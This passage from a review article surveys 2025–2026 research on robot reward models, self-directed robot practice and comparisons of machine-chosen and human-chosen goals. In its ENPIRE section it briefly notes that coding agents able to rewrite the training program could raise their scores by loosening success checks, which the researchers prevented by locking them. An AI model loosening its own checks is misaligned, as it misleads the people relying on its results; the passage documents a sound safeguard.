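| Comparison | 56.6% ± 1.2 |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% ± 1.9 |
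| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% ± 1.9 |

Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, so differences between the judges are hard to detect. Each row also comes from a single training run, and the ± figures measure only how much that run's result varied when the researchers repeated the test. A second training run could plausibly reorder the middle of the table. Qwen3-VL without extra training reached 57.6% with the completion question, slightly more than the version trained for that question.

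RoboReward placed below the starting policy here, despite its better results on the real arm, perhaps because the two tests used it differently. It had learned to score finished attempts, but in this test the program requested a reward every ten steps, when most attempts were still under way.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores more cautiously. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them with the model, and trained the robot to imitate the good ones. They included high-scoring attempts several times in the training data, cut off those with somewhat lower scores after their best moment, and discarded the rest. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

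| Task | Before | Scores from ordinary Qwen3-VL | Scores from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The ordinary model's scores made the robot much worse at opening the drawer. The robot only imitated its own attempts and never searched for high scores, so a model that selects the wrong attempts can do harm even when the robot isn't exploiting its errors. The trained model's scores helped on all four tasks, which is stronger evidence that the extra training helps than the small differences in simulation.

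### Smaller judges

A VLM with 8 billion parameters takes about a third of a second to give a progress score, which is slow for a robot that chooses several actions a second. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) uses a far smaller scoring model, which combines a 21-million-parameter image encoder, a small text encoder and a shallow network trained to rank pairs of situations correctly.

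The labels came from reward functions that engineers had already written for simulated tasks, such as opening a door or pulling a handle. The training data included random movements as well as expert ones, which matters because a robot that has just started learning moves nothing like an expert. The judging model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the possible range. It did worse with larger differences because a drop in reward isn't always visible. For example, an object that has just slipped from the gripper looks almost the same as one it still holds. These figures are for the best camera angle and wording for each task.

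Krack and colleagues also found that the judge generalised to some new settings. But someone has to write exact rewards for the tasks it learns from, so the engineering work moves to an earlier stage, and the judge is less suited to a proposer that can generate any task.

Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose to do without a separate judge. A robot trained on demonstrations already has an image encoder and a set of examples that end in success. After each attempt, the program would turn the final image into a vector *z* and compute

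$$s = e^{-d(z)/\tau}$$

where *d*(*z*) is the average squared distance to the nearest successful endings and τ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. If the robot is supposed to place a cube in a container, a final image that looks like the end of a good demonstration would score close to 1.

This is a proposal, and the paper reports results only for the existing robot, which placed the cube in 28 of 50 trials. The planned tests rightly include a cube held above the container and one lying beside it. As with SIMA 2's three Gemini models, the robot and its judge could make the same mistakes, such as overlooking the gap between gripper and cube.

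### Three ways to organise a robot's practice

Better judges make it more realistic to let a robot practise for hours with little supervision. Three systems from 2026 choose what to practise in different ways. *InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) starts with a task that a person has requested and looks for the missing skill. In FIND, the system from *Find Something You Can't Do*, a program picks from a fixed list whatever the robot currently does badly. For *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks themselves, and coding agents (language models that write and run programs) had to work out how to learn them.

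| | InSight | FIND | ENPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | People name the task, and a VLM finds the missing movements | People wrote eight tasks, and a program picks among them | People |
| Judge during practice | A VLM that compares images from before and after | A VLM that compares images from before and after | Code that coding agents wrote and people helped to refine |
| Other work by people | Demonstrations of basic skills, resetting the scene | 400 demonstrations, 30 rescues in a six-hour run | Examples of success and failure, feedback on the checks and resets |

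### InSight: what does this task still need?

The robot in InSight runs on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The researchers first cut demonstrations into short pieces, such as "close gripper" and "lift upward", so that the robot could carry out each piece on command. It then learns a new task in four steps:

1. A person names the task, for instance pouring the contents of a bottle into a bowl.
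2. A VLM writes a plan and marks the pieces that the robot has never learned. For pouring, these are tilting the bottle forward and tilting it back.
3. The robot carries out the pieces it knows. For each missing piece, the VLM chooses a direction and a distance or angle, and a simple controller makes that movement.
4. A VLM compares images from before and after. If it judges that the whole task succeeded, the missing pieces go into the training data, and the researchers later retrain the robot.

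With 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing a bottle, the robot collected 20 accepted examples of twisting off a cap in 23 attempts (about 40 minutes) and 20 of pouring in 31 attempts (about 85 minutes). After retraining, it succeeded in 92% of 25 twisting trials and 96% of pouring trials. A system that used the same VLM to work out the movements afresh each time succeeded in 32% and 16%. The robot also chained the skills to open a bottle and then pour from it, a sequence of 14 pieces, and succeeded in 80% of trials.

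People judged these final tests, so false positives from the VLM can't have inflated the results. Some may still be among the 20 examples, but evidently too few to spoil the training. As with the demonstrations that Flamingo filtered, the robot only imitates the accepted examples and doesn't search for behaviour that the VLM wrongly accepts.

Each missing piece has to be a movement along or around a single axis, which rules out tying a knot. Wang and colleagues also still had to put the objects back by hand between attempts.

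### FIND: what is the robot bad at?

FIND does away with most of that resetting. Its eight tasks come in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. Whatever state the robot leaves the table in, at least one task usually remains possible. A VLM looks at the table and says which tasks these are. The program then gives each possible task *i* the probability

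$$P_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j} w_j}, \qquad w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1-\hat p_i)$$

where *p̂ᵢ* is the success rate over the last 20 attempts, the sum runs over the tasks that are possible now, and ε is a small number that keeps mastered tasks from disappearing altogether.

Suppose the drawer is open and the robot could close it (90% recent success), put a cube in the bowl (50%) or hang up the mug (20%). The weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the program picks the mug 57% of the time, the cube 36% and the drawer 7%. SIMA 2's task setter can also favour weak skills, but Gemini writes its tasks, while FIND's program can only choose from the researchers' list.

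After the attempt, a VLM compares images of the table before and after, and its verdict is used as the reward and to update the success rate. The researchers tested five VLMs on 100 such pairs of images. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which they went on to use, matched the human labels on all 100 pairs, and the others matched on 95 to 98. These results are far better than the scores on *RoboReward*'s benchmark might suggest. The models are newer, but the task is also easier, because the images all show one familiar table and the answer is only yes or no. A perfect score on 100 pairs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

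Over five training runs, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people in separate trials. The VLM's running estimate at the end was 70.4%. This close agreement is good evidence that most of the improvement was real. The SIMA 2 experiments had no such comparison with human judges. Without the rule that favours weak tasks, the robot improved much more slowly.

In a typical six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and people stepped in 30 times to fix the scene. In 21 cases, an object had fallen into a position that stopped the robot from continuing. In seven, objects were too hard to separate, and in the other two, an object had ended up out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. People stepped in far less often than if they had reset the table after every attempt, but they couldn't have left the robot alone overnight.

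### ENPIRE: a fixed check for each task

A photograph may not be enough to judge success at the tasks in ENPIRE, which include pushing pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. Before training, people supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and coding agents wrote programs that could tell them apart. The check for the pins combines how well the pin lines up in the image, the height of the gripper, and an estimate of the force on the gripper. A pin held near a hole would presumably fail the height or force test even if it looked right in the image.

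The check for threading a zip tie finds the strap and the head in the image and tests whether the strap passes through the head. From one angle, a strap behind the head can look as if it goes through, so the check uses two cameras to prevent false positives. In the cup example, a camera at the side of the shelf would show if the gripper was only holding the cup in front of the shelf.

Xiao and colleagues locked the checks once people were satisfied with them. This prevents the coding agents, which can rewrite the training program, from raising their scores by loosening the checks. Locking does not fix flaws already in a check, but people can look for them in a short program, which is easier than looking for them inside a VLM.

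With the checks in place, the agents tried different training methods on their own. The paper reports success rates of up to 99%, but it counts a trial as successful if the robot manages the task within a fixed number of retries, eight in these experiments. A robot that succeeded on only 44% of individual tries would reach 99% over eight tries if they were independent. The retries aren't independent, since the robot can react to what went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill. That is reasonable for handling pins, but less so for carrying glasses, which a failed try could break.

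The real world was also harder than simulation. Three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two failed on the real robot. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for successful work on this task from about five hours to two.

### Failing at a task is not the same as needing it

FIND's title refers to a robot finding something it can't do. Looking for such tasks is a good way to choose among tasks that are all worth doing, but it can't show that a task is worth doing. Most of FIND's tasks make sense in a home, but the researchers needed pairs of tasks that undo each other so that practice could continue. They included taking a cube out of a bowl largely because it prepares the table for putting the cube back in.

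A robot's failures and a household's needs can point in opposite directions. Suppose a robot succeeds at loading a plate into the dishwasher 80% of the time and at hanging a mug on a stand 20% of the time. FIND's rule would give the mug four times the weight. But if the family asks for ten plates a week and one mug, the robot fails with two plates and 0.8 mugs in an average week. Weighted by need, loading plates should get two and a half times as much practice as hanging mugs:

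| Task | Weight by failure | Requests per week | Expected failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a plate | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Hang a mug | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Even this doesn't account for how serious a failure is. Breaking a plate is worse than leaving a mug on the counter, and dropping a child's medicine is worse than either.

Choosing tasks by failure has a second weakness, because a task the robot can never do keeps the highest possible weight. OMNI avoids this by measuring learning progress, which is zero when the success rate stays at zero. FIND's researchers avoided it by listing tasks the robot could already do some of the time, so people again made the choice that kept the practice useful.

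InSight more directly ties the skills a robot lacks to a need. The paper's example is a robot on Mars that has learned to scoop up rocks and has to sweep dust off its solar panels after a storm. Of the skills the robot lacks, the VLM flags only the sideways push that sweeping requires. In the laboratory version, a robot trained on scooping learned that push and swept successfully in all five trials. The need came from the person who asked for clean panels, and InSight will also look for the skills missing for a pointless request.

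A household robot could estimate a family's needs by recording what they ask for. But people soon stop asking for things that a robot always gets wrong, so the record would have the least data on some of the tasks most worth practising.

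## 2025–2026: Comparing machine-chosen goals with what people want

Because a record of requests has such gaps, someone has to ask people what they want. Most experiments so far have compared a model's goals with lists that researchers wrote. A few studies have compared machine-chosen goals with goals that ordinary people chose, but none of them trained a robot on both.

### The same room, two sets of tasks

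Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Mind the Gap*. They gave 176 people a list of 25 or 32 living-room items, such as pens and chairs, and asked them to invent at least three tasks to pass the time. GPT-4o received the same request. In a second version, it also received one participant's questionnaire answers about values and thinking style, to test whether it would propose tasks that such a person might choose.

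| Kind of task | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and relaxation | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |

When GPT-4o was given a profile, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. When the list included another person, 58% of the participants' tasks involved more than one player, a much larger share than GPT-4o's.

Another 75 people rated tasks without knowing who or what had written them, and found GPT-4o's tasks more fun and more novel. People can therefore rate a proposer's tasks highly even when those tasks almost entirely omit a category that makes up a third of what people choose.

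The result doesn't show that GPT-4o would choose badly for a household robot. The tasks a model suggests depend heavily on the prompt, and LAMP's researchers got household tasks from ChatGPT by asking for them. What people do to pass the time is also a poor guide to what they want a robot to do. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,461 people in the United States what they wanted a robot to do. About 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and WikiHow articles each received fifty ratings on a ten-point scale. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest.

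A model that has learned what people enjoy doing themselves may propose the wrong goals for a robot. For example, one of the tasks that Lu's participants invented was a pillow fight. A proposer that imitated them perfectly might have the robot practise pillow fights when its owners want the bathroom floor scrubbed.

### Choosing goals again and again

A model that proposes goals in a training loop has to choose them repeatedly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions, then guesses its ingredients in order. Two-ingredient potions have 12 possible recipes, and four-ingredient potions have 24. After some practice, players made 144 free choices and then took a surprise test on every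 potion. People received no extra reward for learning the recipes.

The researchers measured how evenly each player spread these choices, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of turns spent on potion *i*. The maximum is ln 6, or about 1.79, when a player chooses all six equally often. A player who spent 90% of turns on one potion and 2% on each of the others would score 0.49. People averaged 1.67, and most of the models scored lower.

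GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed potions correctly more often than people did during the game, but they kept returning to recipes they already knew, and their scores fell in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It chose easy potions and repeated its choices about as often as they did, and it learned nearly every recipe, but its results varied less across runs than results did across people. Instructions to act like the student participants helped little.

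Molinaro and colleagues point out that researchers had used language models to judge what is interesting without directly comparing the models' choices of goals with people's. Their experiment makes that comparison, but the potions are of no use to anyone, so it tests habits of choosing rather than priorities. A training program can block some of these habits. For example, ELLM's filter for achieved goals would stop GPT-5 from brewing the same potion repeatedly. The lack of variety between runs is harder to fix, because running one model more times doesn't reproduce the range of choices that different people make.

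The researchers acknowledge that newer models may behave differently, but their conclusions held when they connected GPT-5.4 to the same on-screen game that people had played.

### Games that people invent

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated each into a program that scores a record of play, so every goal comes with its own reward. The games followed common sense, in that people threw balls and stacked blocks, for instance, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

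The researchers then built a generator that was not a language model. It learned a "fitness" score by comparing the human games with randomly corrupted versions, then altered and recombined programs, keeping those that scored well while preserving variety. A second group of 100 people rated human and generated games on seven five-point scales, giving 892 evaluations.

Generated games of a type that people had also invented got about the same ratings as the human ones. Games of new types scored about 1.4 points lower for seeming human and 1.0 lower for fun. Their parts, such as throwing a golf ball and then placing a block, often made sense separately but not together.

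Raters also scored how helpful each game was for interacting with the simulated room, which is the closest of the seven scales to usefulness as practice. The three groups of games didn't differ significantly on this scale, and games with higher fitness scores tended to get lower ratings. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the fitness score favours the most typical games, which may be too easy to teach a player much. Agreement between raters was fairly low, but the result is a reason not to assume that goals resembling human ones make good practice.

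### How people explore without instructions

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) provides some indirect evidence on whether players care about Crafter's achievements. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children played a slightly simplified version of the game for up to 20 minutes, with no visible score or stated objective. Adults explored better than two kinds of agent trained to seek novelty for a million steps, on all five of the study's measures. Four of the measures count achievements, so people evidently pursued many of them unprompted. But 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft and may have brought its goals with them.

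The study also asked which general objectives go with good exploration. One was the variety of situations a player reached. Another was empowerment, which measures how much control the player's actions give over what happens next:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Here *I* is the information that the action *A* carries about the next state *S′*, given the current state *s*, for the best mix of actions. Empowerment is 2 bits if four actions lead to four different results, and zero if the player's actions have no effect. People with more varied experience and more total empowerment unlocked more achievements. A measure of how much new information players gained was not consistently linked to achievements, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying many actions that do nothing.

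These are correlations, so they don't show that people were pursuing variety or control. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who stated goals more often, such as "I need meat!", also unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The adults showed no such pattern. Stating goals may have helped the children, or those who knew what to do may have said so.

Neither study tests VLM-guided pre-training. Davidson and colleagues did not train an agent on the games, and the agents that Lidayan and colleagues trained received no goals from a model.

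### Steering practice with labels

Hussonnois and colleagues bring people into the training itself. Their method lets a person influence an agent's skills without writing down any goals:

1. The agent starts by practising with rewards for novelty and for making its skills different from one another.
2. At intervals, a person labels short segments of behaviour, either as irrelevant or by category. In the interface for real users, they can also add categories, up to a limit.
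3. A network learns to predict these labels.
4. Each skill has an assigned category, and the agent earns more when the network recognises its behaviour as belonging there.

The added reward is

$$r^{\text{rel}} = \log \frac{e^{q(c^*,\,s,\,a)}}{\sum_{c} e^{q(c,\,s,\,a)}}$$

where *q* is the network's score for a category, given the state *s* and action *a*, and *c\** is the category assigned to the skill. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to that category. If a skill's category is running and the probability is 0.5, the reward is −0.69. If the agent runs more recognisably and the probability rises to 0.9, the reward is −0.11. The weight of this reward grows as labels come in. The program also divides the skills equally among the relevant categories, so the agent can't fill its repertoire with the easiest one.

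The method asks for labels rather than comparisons because a comparison often tells the program little when there are many kinds of behaviour. Suppose half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest fall equally into *n* categories. A label identifies a relevant behaviour half the time. A comparison about one chosen category is informative only if the first segment belongs to it and the second doesn't, which has the probability

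$$x(1-x), \qquad x = \frac{0.5}{n}$$

This is about 11% with four categories and about 3% with 16. In a simple navigation world, skills trained on comparisons covered the desired directions less well as the number of directions grew, while skills trained on labels still covered them fairly evenly.

The way segments are chosen for labelling also matters. With random selection, only 15% of segments from a simulated four-legged body and 2% from a hopping one received a relevant label, because the agents rarely happened on the behaviour the researchers wanted. When the program chose segments that its network predicted to be relevant, the share rose above half for all four simulated bodies.

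In the main experiments, which used 1,400 simulated labels, the method generally beat three unsupervised methods on the test tasks, both before and after further training. With only 40 labels, its skills still did better before further training than those from ComSD, one of the three. But the labels came from the test tasks' rewards, so they gave the method information about the tests that the unsupervised methods lacked. HaSD is a fairer baseline because it also learns from human feedback, in the form of comparisons. The method's advantage over HaSD before further training was not statistically clear.

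The agent learned similar skills in the navigation world when the researchers supplied the labels themselves. Many of the disagreements with the simulated labels concerned paths that ended just outside the target area, which the program rejected but the researchers often accepted.

### Whose priorities?

Supporters of machine-chosen goals can point to their breadth and the human time they save. The people who invented games for Davidson and colleagues took 44 minutes each on average. At that rate, people would need about 74,000 hours to write the 100,000 web tasks that Claude produced for the web agents, though a web request takes less thought than a game. An approximate set of goals may also be good enough, since about two-thirds of the goals in ELLM's main experiment were sensible and achievable. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that matching human goal selection is not always desirable.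 For example, a model might suggest a useful job that nobody in the family had thought of.

A VLM can generate many tasks that differ little from one another. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*, counted how many of a VLM's tasks remained after removing those too similar to one another in image, instruction and label. For one simulated scene, only two of GPT-4o's 108 tasks remained. When the tasks were based on what a robot saw as it moved through the scene, 57 of 108 remained.

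People who checked the system's tasks confirmed that they were physically reasonable, but this doesn't show that anyone wants them done. The tasks are for testing robots, and they include counting objects and saying whether a table is in view, which few households would request.

The opposing view is that models trained on the web tend to propose common tasks that are easy to describe or see. GPT-4o's answers to Lu and colleagues included almost no household tasks, which fits this view, but that result comes from one model and one question about passing the time. LiFT is a better example of the bias towards tasks that are easy to see, because its proposals depended heavily on what the scan of the scene listed. A VLM shown a kitchen can suggest wiping up a visible stain, but it is less likely to suggest checking that a grandmother has taken her tablets.

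Critics can also object that people don't share a single set of priorities. Suppose half of households would give "cook dinner" a 10 and the other half, who enjoy cooking, would give it a 1. The average is 5.5, the same as for a task that everybody finds mildly useful. A robot that follows the average would practise both tasks equally, although cooking is very valuable in half the homes and unwelcome in the rest. *Why Automate This?* (2025) combines the *BEHAVIOR-1K* survey with data on how people spend their time and how they feel, to examine how these and demographic differences relate to the jobs they want automated. Annotators for *Housekeep* often disagreed even about where objects belong. Calibrating a model to pooled preferences, as the SIMA 2 team did for its reward model, doesn't settle whose preferences should count in a particular home.

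The evidence is stronger for using models to suggest tasks than for letting them set priorities. The people affected can quickly strike out bad suggestions, and the experiment with 40 labels hints that a little feedback may help a lot. Those people also need to add what the model left out, which takes more effort than judging a list.

### A test on paper

A fair test would collect tasks from a model and from the intended users in the same rooms, then train agents on both. It could run as follows:

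1. Researchers recruit perhaps 20 households, including people who write little online, and photograph their rooms.
2. Before seeing any suggestions, the residents list 20 tasks they want a robot to do. The interviews in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) offer a model, with questions about a typical day, tasks people find difficult and tasks they would not want a robot to help with.
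3. A VLM sees the photographs and proposes 20 tasks. People from a different household do the same.
4. An editor rewrites every task in the same plain style and mixes the lists, so that polished wording doesn't affect the ratings.
5. The residents rate each task. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024) uses separate five-point scales for how often a routine happens, how important it is and how helpful a robot would be.

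The list from another household shows how well a stranger can guess what the residents want, so a VLM that does as well is at least as good a stand-in for them. The raters must be the residents themselves. *COOPERA* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model "You are the human" and has it approve or reject a robot's proposed tasks. That saves people's time, but here it would only compare one model's output about human needs with another's.

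Ratings measure whether the proposed tasks are useful. To find omissions, the researchers would also calculate coverage:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{h \in H} w_h\, m_h}{\sum_{h \in H} w_h}$$

*H* is the residents' own list, *w_h* is the importance they give to task *h*, and *m_h* is 1 if the proposer suggested the same task and 0 otherwise. Suppose one resident's list begins like this:

| Resident's task | Importance | Did the VLM propose it? |
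|---|---|---|
| Pick things up off the floor | 5 | No |
| Fetch medicine from upstairs | 5 | No |
| Load the dishwasher | 3 | Yes |
| Water the plants | 2 | Yes |

The VLM found two of the four tasks, but its coverage is only 5/15, or 33%. The resident might still rate both suggestions as very helpful.

The last stage compares what agents learn. In simulated copies of the rooms, identical agents would practise the VLM's tasks, the residents' tasks or the other household's tasks for the same length of time. For each set of tasks, one agent would learn from a VLM's rewards and another from checks that people had verified. Among the agents trained with verified checks, any difference in what they learn would come from the goals. Comparing the two agents trained on the same tasks would show how much less an agent learns from the VLM's rewards than from verified checks.

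The agents' final test should use requests that the residents note down over the following two weeks. If it used the lists from step 2, the agents trained on the residents' tasks would already have practised the test tasks. People who don't know how each agent was trained would judge the attempts. If the agents do equally well despite low coverage, the choice of goals matters less than the critics think, as LiFT's near-tie with human-written tasks suggested.

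The researchers would need about 390 independent attempts per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 50% and 60% success. Attempts by one trained agent in one home aren't independent, so they would also need several training runs and enough homes.

Proposed tasks that residents have ruled out need to be counted separately, because an average can hide them. If someone has said that no robot should open their post, the proposer is wrong to suggest it, however well the robot learns to do it.
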